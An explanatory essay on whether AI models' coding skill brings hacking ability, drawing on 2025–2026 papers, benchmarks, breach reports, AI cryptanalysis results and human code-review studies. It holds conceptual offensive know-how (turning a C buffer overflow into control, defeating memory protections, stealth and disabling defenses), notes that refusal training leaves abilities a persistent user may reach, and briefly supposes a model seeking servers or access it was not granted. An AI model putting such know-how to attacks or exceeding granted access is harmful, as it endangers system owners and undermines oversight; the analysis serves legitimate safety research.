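# How far software engineering skill in AI brings the ability to hack

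## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good at writing and repairing software, and some have also become good at breaking into it. AI developers and security researchers want to know how closely the two abilities are linked, and whether a company could train an AI that programs well but cannot hack.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a concrete version of the claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It offered this general-purpose model at first only to selected industry partners and open source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the improvements that made the model better at patching software flaws also made it "substantially more effective at exploiting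 them". They attributed this to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack.

The idea had already appeared a year earlier, in April 2025, in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, the training environments that teach a fictional company's model, Agent-1, to code and browse the web on its own "also make it a good hacker". A self-assessment published in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), judged AI's hacking help to humans very strong but found it unclear how well AIs could hack alone. Mythos Preview came two months later. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent scorecard of 53 predictions from the scenario, puts the arrival of hacking at Mythos Preview's level about a year ahead of the scenario's schedule.

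Most of the capabilities in the scenario arrived later than predicted. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real reported problems in open source projects, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. This counts slightly against the claim, because if hacking ability simply came with coding ability, it should have been late too. But the dates are forecasters' guesses, and the mismatch may only mean that they guessed worse about one ability than the other.

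### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the tests for finding them

Software engineering skill is the ability to write, read, debug, test, review and maintain code, including in large projects and over long tasks. Offensive cyber capability, or hacking ability, is the ability to access or control computer systems without authorization.

Hackers usually start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen official definitions. Several also cover an organization's procedures and internal controls, so a help desk's practice of resetting passwords without checking who is asking would count. IEEE's explainer *Exploit* describes an exploit as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability to make the target do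 something unintended. Attackers often seek arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the target.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of 430 test tasks about vulnerable software, uses an old bug in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, to distinguish a security analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. A PHP function for reading compressed data handled errors badly, so the program could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. A security analysis explains this flaw. A proof of concept is a small input that makes PHP crash, which demonstrates the bug but gives an attacker little else of use. The exploit uses the same bug to open a remote shell, a command line on someone else's server.

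The line between a proof of concept and an exploit is blurry. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to score, on a four-step scale, how far each proof of concept would get an attacker. Pairs of experts gave the same score only about half the time, though they agreed 82% of the time on whether a case was safe or risky. Any statement that a model "can find bugs but can't exploit them" is therefore somewhat imprecise.

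A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It also helps attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was (Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug") and many machines keep running the old version.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Carlini and colleagues put a project and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, and asked the model Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, it read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to check, added debugging code if that helped, and ended with either a bug report or the conclusion that there was no bug. Ordinary coding agents do nearly the same things from minute to minute. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes them as navigating a project, editing files, running tests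 and repairing their own failures.

One of the two main exercises researchers use to measure hacking ability is the capture-the-flag task, in which the contestant proves success by retrieving a hidden string from a target system. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, relies on Cybench, a collection of 40 such tasks from four professional competitions. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to 25 hours per task. Dean considers real hacking harder, partly because competition organizers pick problems that have a solution. To allow for this, Dean applies a factor of five, assuming that a real team would try about five approaches before one worked.

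A cyber range comes closer to a real break-in. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes simulated versions of an organization's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. People train on these ranges, which can also be used to test an AI. To succeed, the AI must complete many steps of an attack, and failing one can block all the later ones.

### How a model learns to program

A model gets its coding skill in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (word fragment) across an enormous body of writing and code. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model further on source code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens of whole projects, and on records of how programmers had changed code to solve reported problems. The team also planted bugs in working projects,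 keeping a bug only if the project's existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 repair tasks that a computer can mark. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks like these, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) details one such scheme, in which the reward depends on whether the code compiles and passes its tests, with no human grader.

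This recipe requires no lessons in hacking, but it rewards a model hundreds of thousands of times for tracing a failure to a flaw in someone else's code. A machine can also check the results of hacking, such as whether a program crashed or whether the model submitted the correct hidden string, so a developer could train a hacking model with much the same setup. Training on ordinary bugs doesn't by itself show how well a model can hack without that extra practice.

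### Three theses that people run together

Someone who calls coding and hacking entangled might mean any of these:

1. Shared skills. Building software and attacking it draw on the same abilities.
2. Joint growth. Models that are better at coding are better at hacking.
3. Inseparability. No affordable way of training yields strong coding without strong hacking.

Anthropic says that software engineering and hacking abilities grow together, and gives a cause. The sentence in *AI 2027* describes the effect of one kind of training environment. Neither rules out that some other training would separate the two abilities, although readers can easily think they do.

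The case that software engineering and hacking share skills starts from what an attack is. In the most general version of the case, *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (2026) argues that every system accepts inputs, and that an attacker who chooses them carefully is in effect writing a program that the target runs by mistake. This argument assumes a digital, discrete and computable environment, so it covers the PHP bug but not the obliging help desk. The paper describes what kind of problem hacking is and does not claim that current models can solve it unaided.

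Surveys of the field also suggest overlap. In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list program repair, testing and code review as engineering tasks, and vulnerability repair, vulnerability detection and fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks) as security tasks. The two lists are similar, but Lin and colleagues also point out that researchers mostly gather evidence about the two areas separately, and that finishing an engineering task does not show that the result is secure. A coder can be excellent at writing software that works without seeing how it might be abused. It would count against shared skills if the decisive steps in real attacks required things that programmers rarely practice, or if strong programmers found no more vulnerabilities than weak ones.

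Joint growth is easier to measure, but also easier to assume without testing. Dean needed to forecast hacking ability beyond the point where models solve all of Cybench, so he extended the curve using models' ability to speed up AI research, which he took to be "highly correlated with hacking capabilities". This is a sensible stopgap for a forecast, but it assumes the correlation, so it can't be evidence for it. A good number of models ranking near the top in coding but in the middle in hacking, or the reverse, would count against joint growth.

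A model may score low on a hacking task because it refuses to try. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models whose makers keep the weights private, and five of them refused every request in the risky category. Their results on those requests mostly reflect the makers' policies rather than the models' ability.

Inseparability is a much stronger thesis than the other two, which do not establish it even together. Two fields can share skills and still be separable, as medicine and biology show. Medicine relies heavily on biology, and a language model that learns one also learns a fair amount of the other. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text, one word fragment at a time, and trained models on the rest. Their largest models scored around chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and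 not noticeably worse in more distant subjects. On medical text, the largest model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Two abilities can also improve together because models get larger and train on more data, even if neither ability depends on the other. Scores in virology and nuclear physics rise together this way, but nobody supposes that learning one requires the other. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on general text plus virology, leaving out nuclear physics and some other specialties. The models kept their virology knowledge but fell behind ordinary models on the omitted fields, and the gap widened as the models grew.

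Both examples show only that the inference is bad. Medicine and nuclear physics are largely bodies of knowledge, with vocabularies that a filter can recognize. Hacking may be more like a use of general programming skill, which would leave much less to filter out. Roland and colleagues concede that where an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method". The models in both studies were also tiny by current standards.

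A single model could refute the claim that coding skill and hacking ability are inseparable. It would have to do well on demanding programming work, cost roughly as much to train as other models, and hack badly even after a determined person had tried to bring out the ability, for instance by training it further on examples of attacks. A model that merely refuses to hack wouldn't qualify. Evidence for the claim is harder to find, because after any failed attempt to separate the two, the next might still work. The strongest evidence to hope for is a series of serious attempts that all fail in the same way, either by damaging the model's coding or by leaving its hacking ability easy to recover.

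It also matters which hacking skill a developer tries to remove. Few developers would want to remove the ability to recognize vulnerabilities, because a model without it is a poor code reviewer. They might be glad to remove exploit development, the step from the PHP crash to the remote shell. Exploit development could be separable from software engineering skill even if vulnerability discovery is not, and that would give developers a useful way to limit hacking ability.

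### Why inseparability matters most

If inseparability holds, developers cannot make a useful coding AI safe by keeping it unable to hack. Roland and colleagues point out that a developer who cannot give different users different abilities must either release a dual-use capability to everyone or withhold its benefits from everyone. Companies that sell coding models are unlikely to withhold coding ability. Safety would then depend on training the model to refuse, screening its traffic with separate systems, choosing who gets access and monitoring what the model does. Roland and colleagues note that refusal training and screening leave the underlying ability in place, where a persistent user may still reach it. If inseparability fails, a company could reserve the full model for security teams it trusts and give other customers one that programs well but is of little use for hacking. That would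 help protect against criminals and against a model that itself sought servers or access it had not been granted.

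## What an attack requires and how much of it is ordinary programming

Breaking into an organization's computers usually takes many steps, and only some of them involve a software flaw. MITRE, a US nonprofit, keeps a catalog called ATT&CK of what real attackers do. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 version sorts attacks on organizations' networks into 15 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and 222 techniques for achieving them. An older list of the tactics from the security company Palo Alto Networks runs from reconnaissance and first entry to stealing data and doing damage. Finding new flaws isn't a separate tactic, and the one called "discovery" means looking around a network after getting in.

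The seven stages in this table group the work differently. Three of them concern software flaws, because that is where attackers and programmers have the most in common.

| Stage | Work that programmers and administrators already do | Work particular to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scripting web requests, reading documentation, checking software versions | Choosing victims, studying staff in order to deceive them |
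| Vulnerability discovery | Reading unfamiliar code, tracing data flow, fuzzing | Reverse engineering programs without their source code |
| Confirming the flaw | Reproducing a crash, writing test inputs, using a debugger | Very little, if the attacker has a copy to test on |
| Exploit development | Writing and debugging low-level code | Defeating memory protections, combining several flaws |
| Moving through the network | Logging in to remote machines, reading configuration files, managing permissions | Stealing credentials, gaining rights that an account should not have |
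| Keeping access | Setting up accounts, services and scheduled jobs | Disguising them so that they survive a clean-up |
| Avoiding detection | Reading logs, configuring monitoring tools | Blending in with normal activity, disabling defenses unnoticed |

### The stages in order

Reconnaissance often determines how much of the rest of the attack is necessary. In penetration testing, professionals attack a client's systems with permission, to find the weak points before a criminal does. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a common routine in which the tester reads a version number off a server's greeting or an error message and compares it with a catalog of known vulnerabilities. If there is a match and an exploit already exists, the tester fills in the target's details and runs it. A programmer who checks a project for outdated libraries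 does the first half of this routine. An attacker who gets a match can skip the next three stages.

Without a match, the attacker has to find a flaw. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes what an AI agent must do when it receives a whole project and nobody has marked the vulnerable functions. It has to understand how data moves through the program and in what order the parts run, identify likely weak spots, and construct an input that passes every check on the way and triggers the flaw. This requires some knowledge of security principles, but otherwise resembles difficult debugging. The work is much less like ordinary programming when the source code is missing, because the attacker must reverse engineer the compiled program, working out what it does from its machine instructions. Most programmers never need to do this.

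Confirming a flaw is the stage closest to everyday programming. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash a patched version. The Alibaba team that planted bugs to train a coding model used nearly the same check, so in both cases the model has to tie a failure to one particular flaw.

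Exploit development relies more on specialized skill than any other part of an attack. Zhuo and colleagues count reverse engineering, building the exploit and checking that it works as fixed costs, which are about the same whether a program has a hundred users or a hundred million. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to cut these costs enough to make obscure and poorly maintained systems worth attacking too.

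Once inside a network, an attacker works much like a new system administrator without documentation, learning which machines exist, which accounts can reach them, and where the valuable data is. Experience carries over well because company networks resemble each other. Happe and Cito cite industry studies in which more than 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 rely mainly on one Microsoft product, Active Directory, to manage logins, and testers repeatedly find the same insecure settings. Keeping access can be as simple as adding a user account or a scheduled job, using the same commands an administrator might run with permission.

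Only part of evading defenses resembles ordinary software work. In the April 2026 version of ATT&CK, MITRE split the old tactic of defense evasion in two. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth now covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behavior, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or degrading security controls. Turning off a monitoring service is a normal administrative act, so an AI agent that can manage servers probably knows how to do it. Stealth has hardly any counterpart in programming. Good engineers write software that logs what it does and makes failures obvious, and coding tasks graded by automated tests don't reward avoiding detection.

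### One missing length check, four jobs

A small example shows where a programmer's work and an attacker's work part. This function, in the language C, greets a visitor by name:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char copy[16];
    strcpy(copy, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", copy);
}
```

The second line reserves 16 bytes of memory. The third copies the whole name into them without checking whether it fits. C marks the end of a text with one extra byte, so a name of up to 15 plain letters is safe. A name of 40 letters takes 41 bytes, and the last 25 overwrite whatever the program stores next to the reserved memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

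A code reviewer may spot the problem without running anything, since `strcpy` is notorious for it. The useful part of the review is tracing where the name comes from. The flaw can't currently be triggered if another part of the program already limits names to ten letters, but anybody on the internet can trigger it if the name comes straight from a web form. Either way, the reviewer asks for a length check and goes on to the next file.

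The person debugging starts instead from a complaint that the service crashes about once a week. The crashes turn out to coincide with long names. The bug looks random because some long names do no visible harm, as their extra bytes land in memory the program isn't using. A memory-checking tool stops the program at the first bad write and identifies the third line as the source. The person debugging now has an input that reliably exposes the fault, which in security is called a proof of concept.

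Fixing the function takes one line, but the patch author must decide whether to reject long names or cut them short. Cutting is friendlier, but it might make two long names identical. That is harmless in a greeting but dangerous if the program later uses the name to decide whose account to open. The patch author also writes a test with names of 15 and 16 letters to check that the fault stays fixed. The 16-letter name is the shortest that overflows, so the test is also a proof of concept. In an open source project anyone can read it, which is one reason attackers study patches.

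An attacker does much the same work up to this point. They find the line, check that outside input reaches it, and make the program crash. The other three can stop there, but for an attacker who wants control, a crash is close to a failure because a crashed program can't carry out instructions. The attacker wants to choose what the extra bytes overwrite. Near the 16 bytes, the program typically stores the address where it should resume after `greet` finishes. An attacker who controls that address has some control over what the program does next.

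Modern systems make this hard. The compiler can place a secret value beside the stored address, and the program shuts down if that value has changed. The operating system can shuffle memory addresses every time the program starts, and it can block code from running in areas meant for data. To get past these defenses, the attacker may need a second flaw, one that leaks the contents of memory. They must also make the attack work on a machine they have never seen, perhaps with only one try before someone notices.

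None of the other three has to know any of this. The patch author can fix `greet` without knowing whether the flaw was exploitable, and many confirmed flaws aren't. ExploitGym, as Epoch AI describes it, is a set of 898 real vulnerabilities on which models try to achieve arbitrary code execution with the standard protections switched off. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow arbitrary code execution even then.

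Turning a crash into a break-in takes a lot of specialized work with memory flaws like this one. Other flaws require almost none. Suppose a shop's website shows a customer's invoice at an address ending in 1041, and changing the number to 1042 brings up somebody else's. A tester who demonstrates this bug has carried out the attack. A model with no skill in exploit development could do it too, so removing only that skill would protect programs written in C much more than the average web shop.

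### The argument from shared tasks

Zhuo and colleagues put the case for overlap in a single sentence. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "resembles software development", they write, and AI agents are already strong at software engineering. To get from there to the conclusion that a good coding model has much of what it needs to hack, one needs four premises:

1. An attack breaks down into tasks.
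2. Most of these tasks are ones that programmers and system administrators already do.
3. A model that has learned a task in its ordinary setting can also do it in an attack.
4. The model can learn the remaining skills cheaply, do without them, or get their results from somewhere else.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The table suggests that the second holds up well if we only count tasks. But the tasks are not equally hard, and an attack can fail at any of them, so lacking one skill can outweigh having many of the skills that attacks share with ordinary programming. Suppose a model gets through each of the seven stages 90% of the time, independently. It then completes about 48% of its attacks. If its success rate at exploit development alone drops to 5%, it completes fewer than 3%, even though its success rate at the other six stages is unchanged.

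How much this matters depends on the attacker. A success rate of about 3% is of little use to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, but a criminal who tries a thousand small companies at that rate gets into about 27. Zhuo and colleagues argue on these grounds that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers, because each attempt costs little and a few successes pay for the rest. The reasoning is sound as long as a failed attempt doesn't warn the other 999 companies. Avoiding that takes stealth, the skill that programming teaches least.

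Looking at tasks can't establish the third premise, which is about transfer. The four jobs on `greet` make transfer plausible up to the crash, because until then the attacker and the debugger do nearly the same things. Zhuo and colleagues' own survey of benchmarks gives some reason for caution. In early 2026, the best agents scored 78.8% on a standard test of fixing bugs but only 28.9% on CyberGym. By June, however, Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated. That could mean that coding skill transferred after a delay, or that developers had begun to train for security tasks. Zhuo and colleagues also found that no benchmark covered chaining several exploits or remotely controlling machines already taken over, so researchers had measured the parts of an attack that look like programming better than the rest.

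Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Zhuo and colleagues argue in a position paper that the risk comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code, so removing explicit examples of exploits from the training data would not remove the capability. They do not test this with a training experiment. Their prediction is reasonable for the tampered invoice address, but it is much less obvious for defeating memory protections, because a model would have to reinvent techniques that took human specialists years to work out.

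### Unintended behavior and stolen passwords

A critic might grant that programmers and attackers perform similar operations, but argue that attackers look for behavior nobody intended, while programmers think about what code should do. An attacker, for example, sees the name in `greet` as a way to rewrite memory. On this view, training a model to make software work teaches it the wrong habit for attacking software.

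This objection underrates how much of programming deals with unintended behavior. Debugging is almost entirely about finding and fixing it. People who write tests try empty names, names in other alphabets and names ten thousand letters long because they expect that somebody forgot to handle them. The objection applies more strongly to exploit development, because a tester can stop once the program misbehaves, while an attacker has to turn the misbehavior into something that works reliably.

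Happe and Cito's work suggests another reply, that everyday hacking needs less of this imagination than outsiders suppose. In the interviews they cite, professional testers describe reusing what they learned as software developers, in capture-the-flag practice and on earlier assignments. A tester who finds one outdated login method guesses that the rest of the network is run according to ten-year-old practices and picks attacks to match. Language models are good at this kind of pattern-matching. Their mistakes are also tolerable in this work, because an invented weakness is in effect a guess, and testers guess all the time.

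Happe and Cito call this reply speculation. They rely on a handful of studies and one author's 13 years in the profession, and they leave out researchers who look for new kinds of vulnerability. Their account also weakens the link between coding skill and hacking ability. If models hack well because they were trained on thousands of blog posts and capture-the-flag walkthroughs, part of the ability comes from those texts, and a developer could try to filter them out of the training data.

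The other objection is that many break-ins need no flaw in code. The best-known figures come from the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) of the telecommunications company Verizon. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Its findings seem at first to support the case for coding. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this the most common way in, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The share that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

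The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives figures from the same report for whole attacks, not just their first steps. Credential abuse played a part in 39% of breaches, and a human element, such as deception or error, played a part in 62%. Attackers exploited no vulnerability in 83% of privilege escalations, where they gain more rights than the account should have. Excessive permissions, careless settings and stolen passwords were often enough.

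These numbers reflect what attackers found convenient, not everything they could have done. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. If finding new flaws becomes easy, the proportions could change considerably.

Much of the work that involves no code flaw is still technical. Competent administrators read permission settings and notice when one is far too generous, and a coding agent that works through a command line gets practice at this. Happe and Cito report that language models, once inside a network, recognize passwords in ordinary text files and use them in later steps. An attacker can also pay someone else for the human part. Help Net Security describes brokers who package and sell stolen credentials, so that ransomware gangs can buy access and concentrate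 on moving through the network.

The replies do not address deception itself. Talking a help desk into resetting a password takes fluency and nerve, and a language model that can do it did not learn how from fixing bugs. Attackers already use AI well beyond code. Infosecurity Magazine reports Verizon's finding that the median attacker researched or used AI help in 15 different documented techniques. So programming skill accounts for a large part of hacking ability, but plainly not all of it. This also limits what a developer could gain by removing exploit development from a coding model, since those 83% of privilege escalations would remain as feasible as before.

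### Attacks that begin in mathematics

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a fast enough method can read protected messages or forge a signature without exploiting a software bug or tricking an employee. In 2026, AI systems began to make progress on such problems.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased Claude models to find them. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. A panel of cryptographers examined it, and the Cryptography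 Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that attacking current US standards this way would take a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves out of reach. The result matters because scaling up these standards in a certain way would add much less quantum security than experts had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve soon. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

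RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) covers findings from November 2026. It reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures with 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Old 1024-bit keys are still used in neglected equipment, where a forged signature could make a malicious update look like the manufacturer's own.

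Programming played a part in at least one discovery of this kind. In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos Preview. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, identifies them as an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic says the model found the HAWK attack after an extensive literature review, much mathematical reasoning and many computational experiments, with occasional guidance from people. The model worked in a setup similar to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and then wrote a program to check the attack from end to end. Coding skill let it test its ideas and verify the answer, but the attack itself was mathematical.

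The most consequential findings may be unpublished. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which the internet's security relies. The flaws are mathematical and have no connection with the lattice papers. Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

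A mathematical break is rarely a whole attack, because the attacker still has to intercept the right traffic or deliver the forged update, and then carry out the later stages. But to remove this source of offensive ability, a developer would have to make the model worse at mathematics, since filtering out exploits or even making it worse at code would not remove it.

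## Whether good programmers make good hackers: studies of people

Comparing tasks cannot show whether someone who builds software well is also good at breaking it. Researchers have studied this in people, mostly through experiments in which developers look for flaws in code. The closest to a direct test is a series of contests run from the University of Maryland, in which most teams both built software and tried to break it.

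### Teams that built software and then attacked it

In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), Ruef, Hicks and colleagues analyzed contests held in 2015. Small teams had about two weeks to write a program to a specification. One task was a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system, and the other was a cash machine and its bank server. Teams then had about two weeks to look for defects in each other's programs, with access to the source code. A defect counted only if the team submitted a test that demonstrated it. In the cash machine task, attackers could control the network between the machine and the server. One team recorded a withdrawal message and sent it again, so the bank debited the account twice.

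Of the 108 teams in the attacking round, 93 had built a program that passed the organizers' tests. After adjusting for team size and contest, Ruef and colleagues found that these teams discovered about 5.4 more security bugs than the others (p = 0.012, meaning chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 80 tries). Each additional team member raised the number found by about 1.2, so having built a working program helped as much as four or five extra people. They left average years of programming experience out of the final model because it did not improve the prediction enough.

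In a longer article with the same title, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) added a 2016 contest about a database with many users. With 141 teams in the analysis, the builders' advantage shrank to 4.0 bugs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.9), so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing. The model explained about a fifth of the variation between teams.

This contest is the best evidence from people that good builders also tend to be good at breaking programs, but it has a serious weakness. The successful builders had just spent two weeks on the same kind of program they were about to attack, and knew where a tired team was likely to cut corners. A good programmer who had never written a bank server would lack that advantage. Teams also weren't randomly assigned to be builders, so the successful ones may have had more free time or cared more about winning. Parker and colleagues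 point out that 18 of the teams tried to build a program and failed. If those teams failed because they were weaker programmers, general programming ability probably helps with attacks, but the contest data don't show why they failed.

Most of the contestants came from an online cybersecurity program and had already passed courses on software security and cryptography. The contests therefore show what experience building software adds for people with security training, but provide little evidence about programmers without that training.

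The contests also tested the easier end of hacking. In the 2016 contest, Parker and colleagues saw no sophisticated attacks, only tests of edge cases that the builders had forgotten. That favors the idea that programming and hacking share skills, since any careful tester tries edge cases. But a team could score by crashing a program, reading its secrets or tampering with its data, and never had to run its own code on the target, so the results bear on vulnerability discovery much more than on exploit development.

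### Ordinary experience is a poor guide

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective, which suggests that programming skill alone is not enough to find vulnerabilities. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so their higher counts may partly reflect a greater willingness to flag code as vulnerable.

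Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured how well the same people found ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities. They asked 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Every version of the code contained an ordinary bug, which was a special case that the program handled wrongly, and one of two vulnerabilities. The participants did not know that the study was about security.

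For 80 participants, the vulnerability was SQL injection. Their program put user input directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter part of a query instead of an employee number and change what the database did. The other 66 participants got a program that accepted any whole number as an amount, including negative ones, which let a user gain something they shouldn't.

In Braz and colleagues' study, 76 participants found the ordinary bug and 66 found the vulnerability. If both depended on one general reviewing skill, people who found the bug should have been more likely to find the vulnerability. The study's regression, a model that separates the effects of several factors, estimates that their odds of finding it were about 40% higher. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from less than half the odds to about four times the odds, so it is compatible with no link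 and with a strong one. The model also adjusts for how often people reviewed code, which did predict success, and this may have removed part of the effect of general reviewing skill.

The type of vulnerability mattered much more. Participants found SQL injection 65% of the time and the negative-number flaw 21% of the time, although both come from trusting the user's input and checking that input would fix either. Security textbooks cover SQL injection, and many participants said they recognized it from knowledge or experience, while the negative-number flaw required them to work out an attack. So a developer's success depended heavily on having seen the flaw before, and years of professional programming were not a significant predictor.

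### What happens when somebody asks them to look

Developers may also miss vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for any. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed roughly 180 people, most of them experienced developers, about what they focus on in code review. Only 9 mentioned security without prompting. When then asked about it, 111 said they always considered it, though some presumably said so because it seemed the right answer to give.

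Experiments can test whether reviewers miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for one or because they wouldn't recognize it. In the 2021 study, Braz and colleagues told participants after their first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 new participants the code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities: it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method attackers can break quickly. One group received ordinary instructions, and another learned that the researchers were interested in security.

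| Vulnerability | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Negative number | 14 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 | 19 of 41 |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 | 25 of 41 |

In the top two rows, the same people looked twice, and the right-hand column includes those who succeeded the first time. The bottom two rows compare separate groups. Two other groups in the 2022 experiment got a security checklist as well as the instruction, and one group's checklist was tailored to the code under review. They did no better than the group that got only the instruction.

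The prompt had a large effect, which means that much of the apparent lack of skill is inattention. It had less effect on the flaw for which developers knew no standard attack. Even after the warning, 45 of 66 participants never found the negative number, and eight of them mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Among those who missed the outdated password protection (MD5) despite the instruction, the usual explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. The prompt helps people use what they already know, so it doesn't help those who don't know that MD5 is broken.

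Interviews fit this account. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for flaws with permission. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, largely because their experience had given them different knowledge of security. This evidence comes from working professionals, but it is weaker than an experiment because interviews record how people describe their work rather than how well they do it.

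An analysis of 159,254 code reviews from the Chromium browser project suggests that reviewers' experience with vulnerabilities matters. Files were less likely to contain vulnerabilities if their reviewers had earlier taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, perhaps because risky files attract more attention.

The studies support a limited version of the shared-skills thesis. Programming skill helps people find vulnerabilities, especially in software like their own, but years of ordinary programming do not make someone good at it. People also need to have seen vulnerabilities before and to be looking for them. None of the experiments tested reverse engineering, because participants always had the source code. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka observed experts reverse engineering software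 and described it as an essential and time-consuming part of finding vulnerabilities.

### Why people specialize

Most programmers are not hackers. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of twelve security professionals, describes testing security by attacking systems as a job for specialists and reports a chronic shortage of them. There are far more programmers, so if programming well were enough, companies could end the shortage by reassigning some of their developers to this work.

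The division of labor between human programmers and hackers understates how often the two abilities will occur together in AI models trained in the usual way. People specialize partly because a career is short. Someone who spends ten years building online shops cannot spend the same ten years learning to defeat memory protections, and employers mostly pay developers to deliver features. A single pretraining run, which the AI developer pays for once, can cover programming manuals, bug reports and accounts of break-ins, so a language model does not have to specialize in the same way.

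This argument suggests that the two skills grow together, but not that they are inseparable, since a developer could still try to filter out texts about hacking. The resulting model might be like the reviewers who had never seen a particular flaw. It could still do harm, because about a third of those reviewers eventually found the negative number, and a model could try the same thing on thousands of programs.

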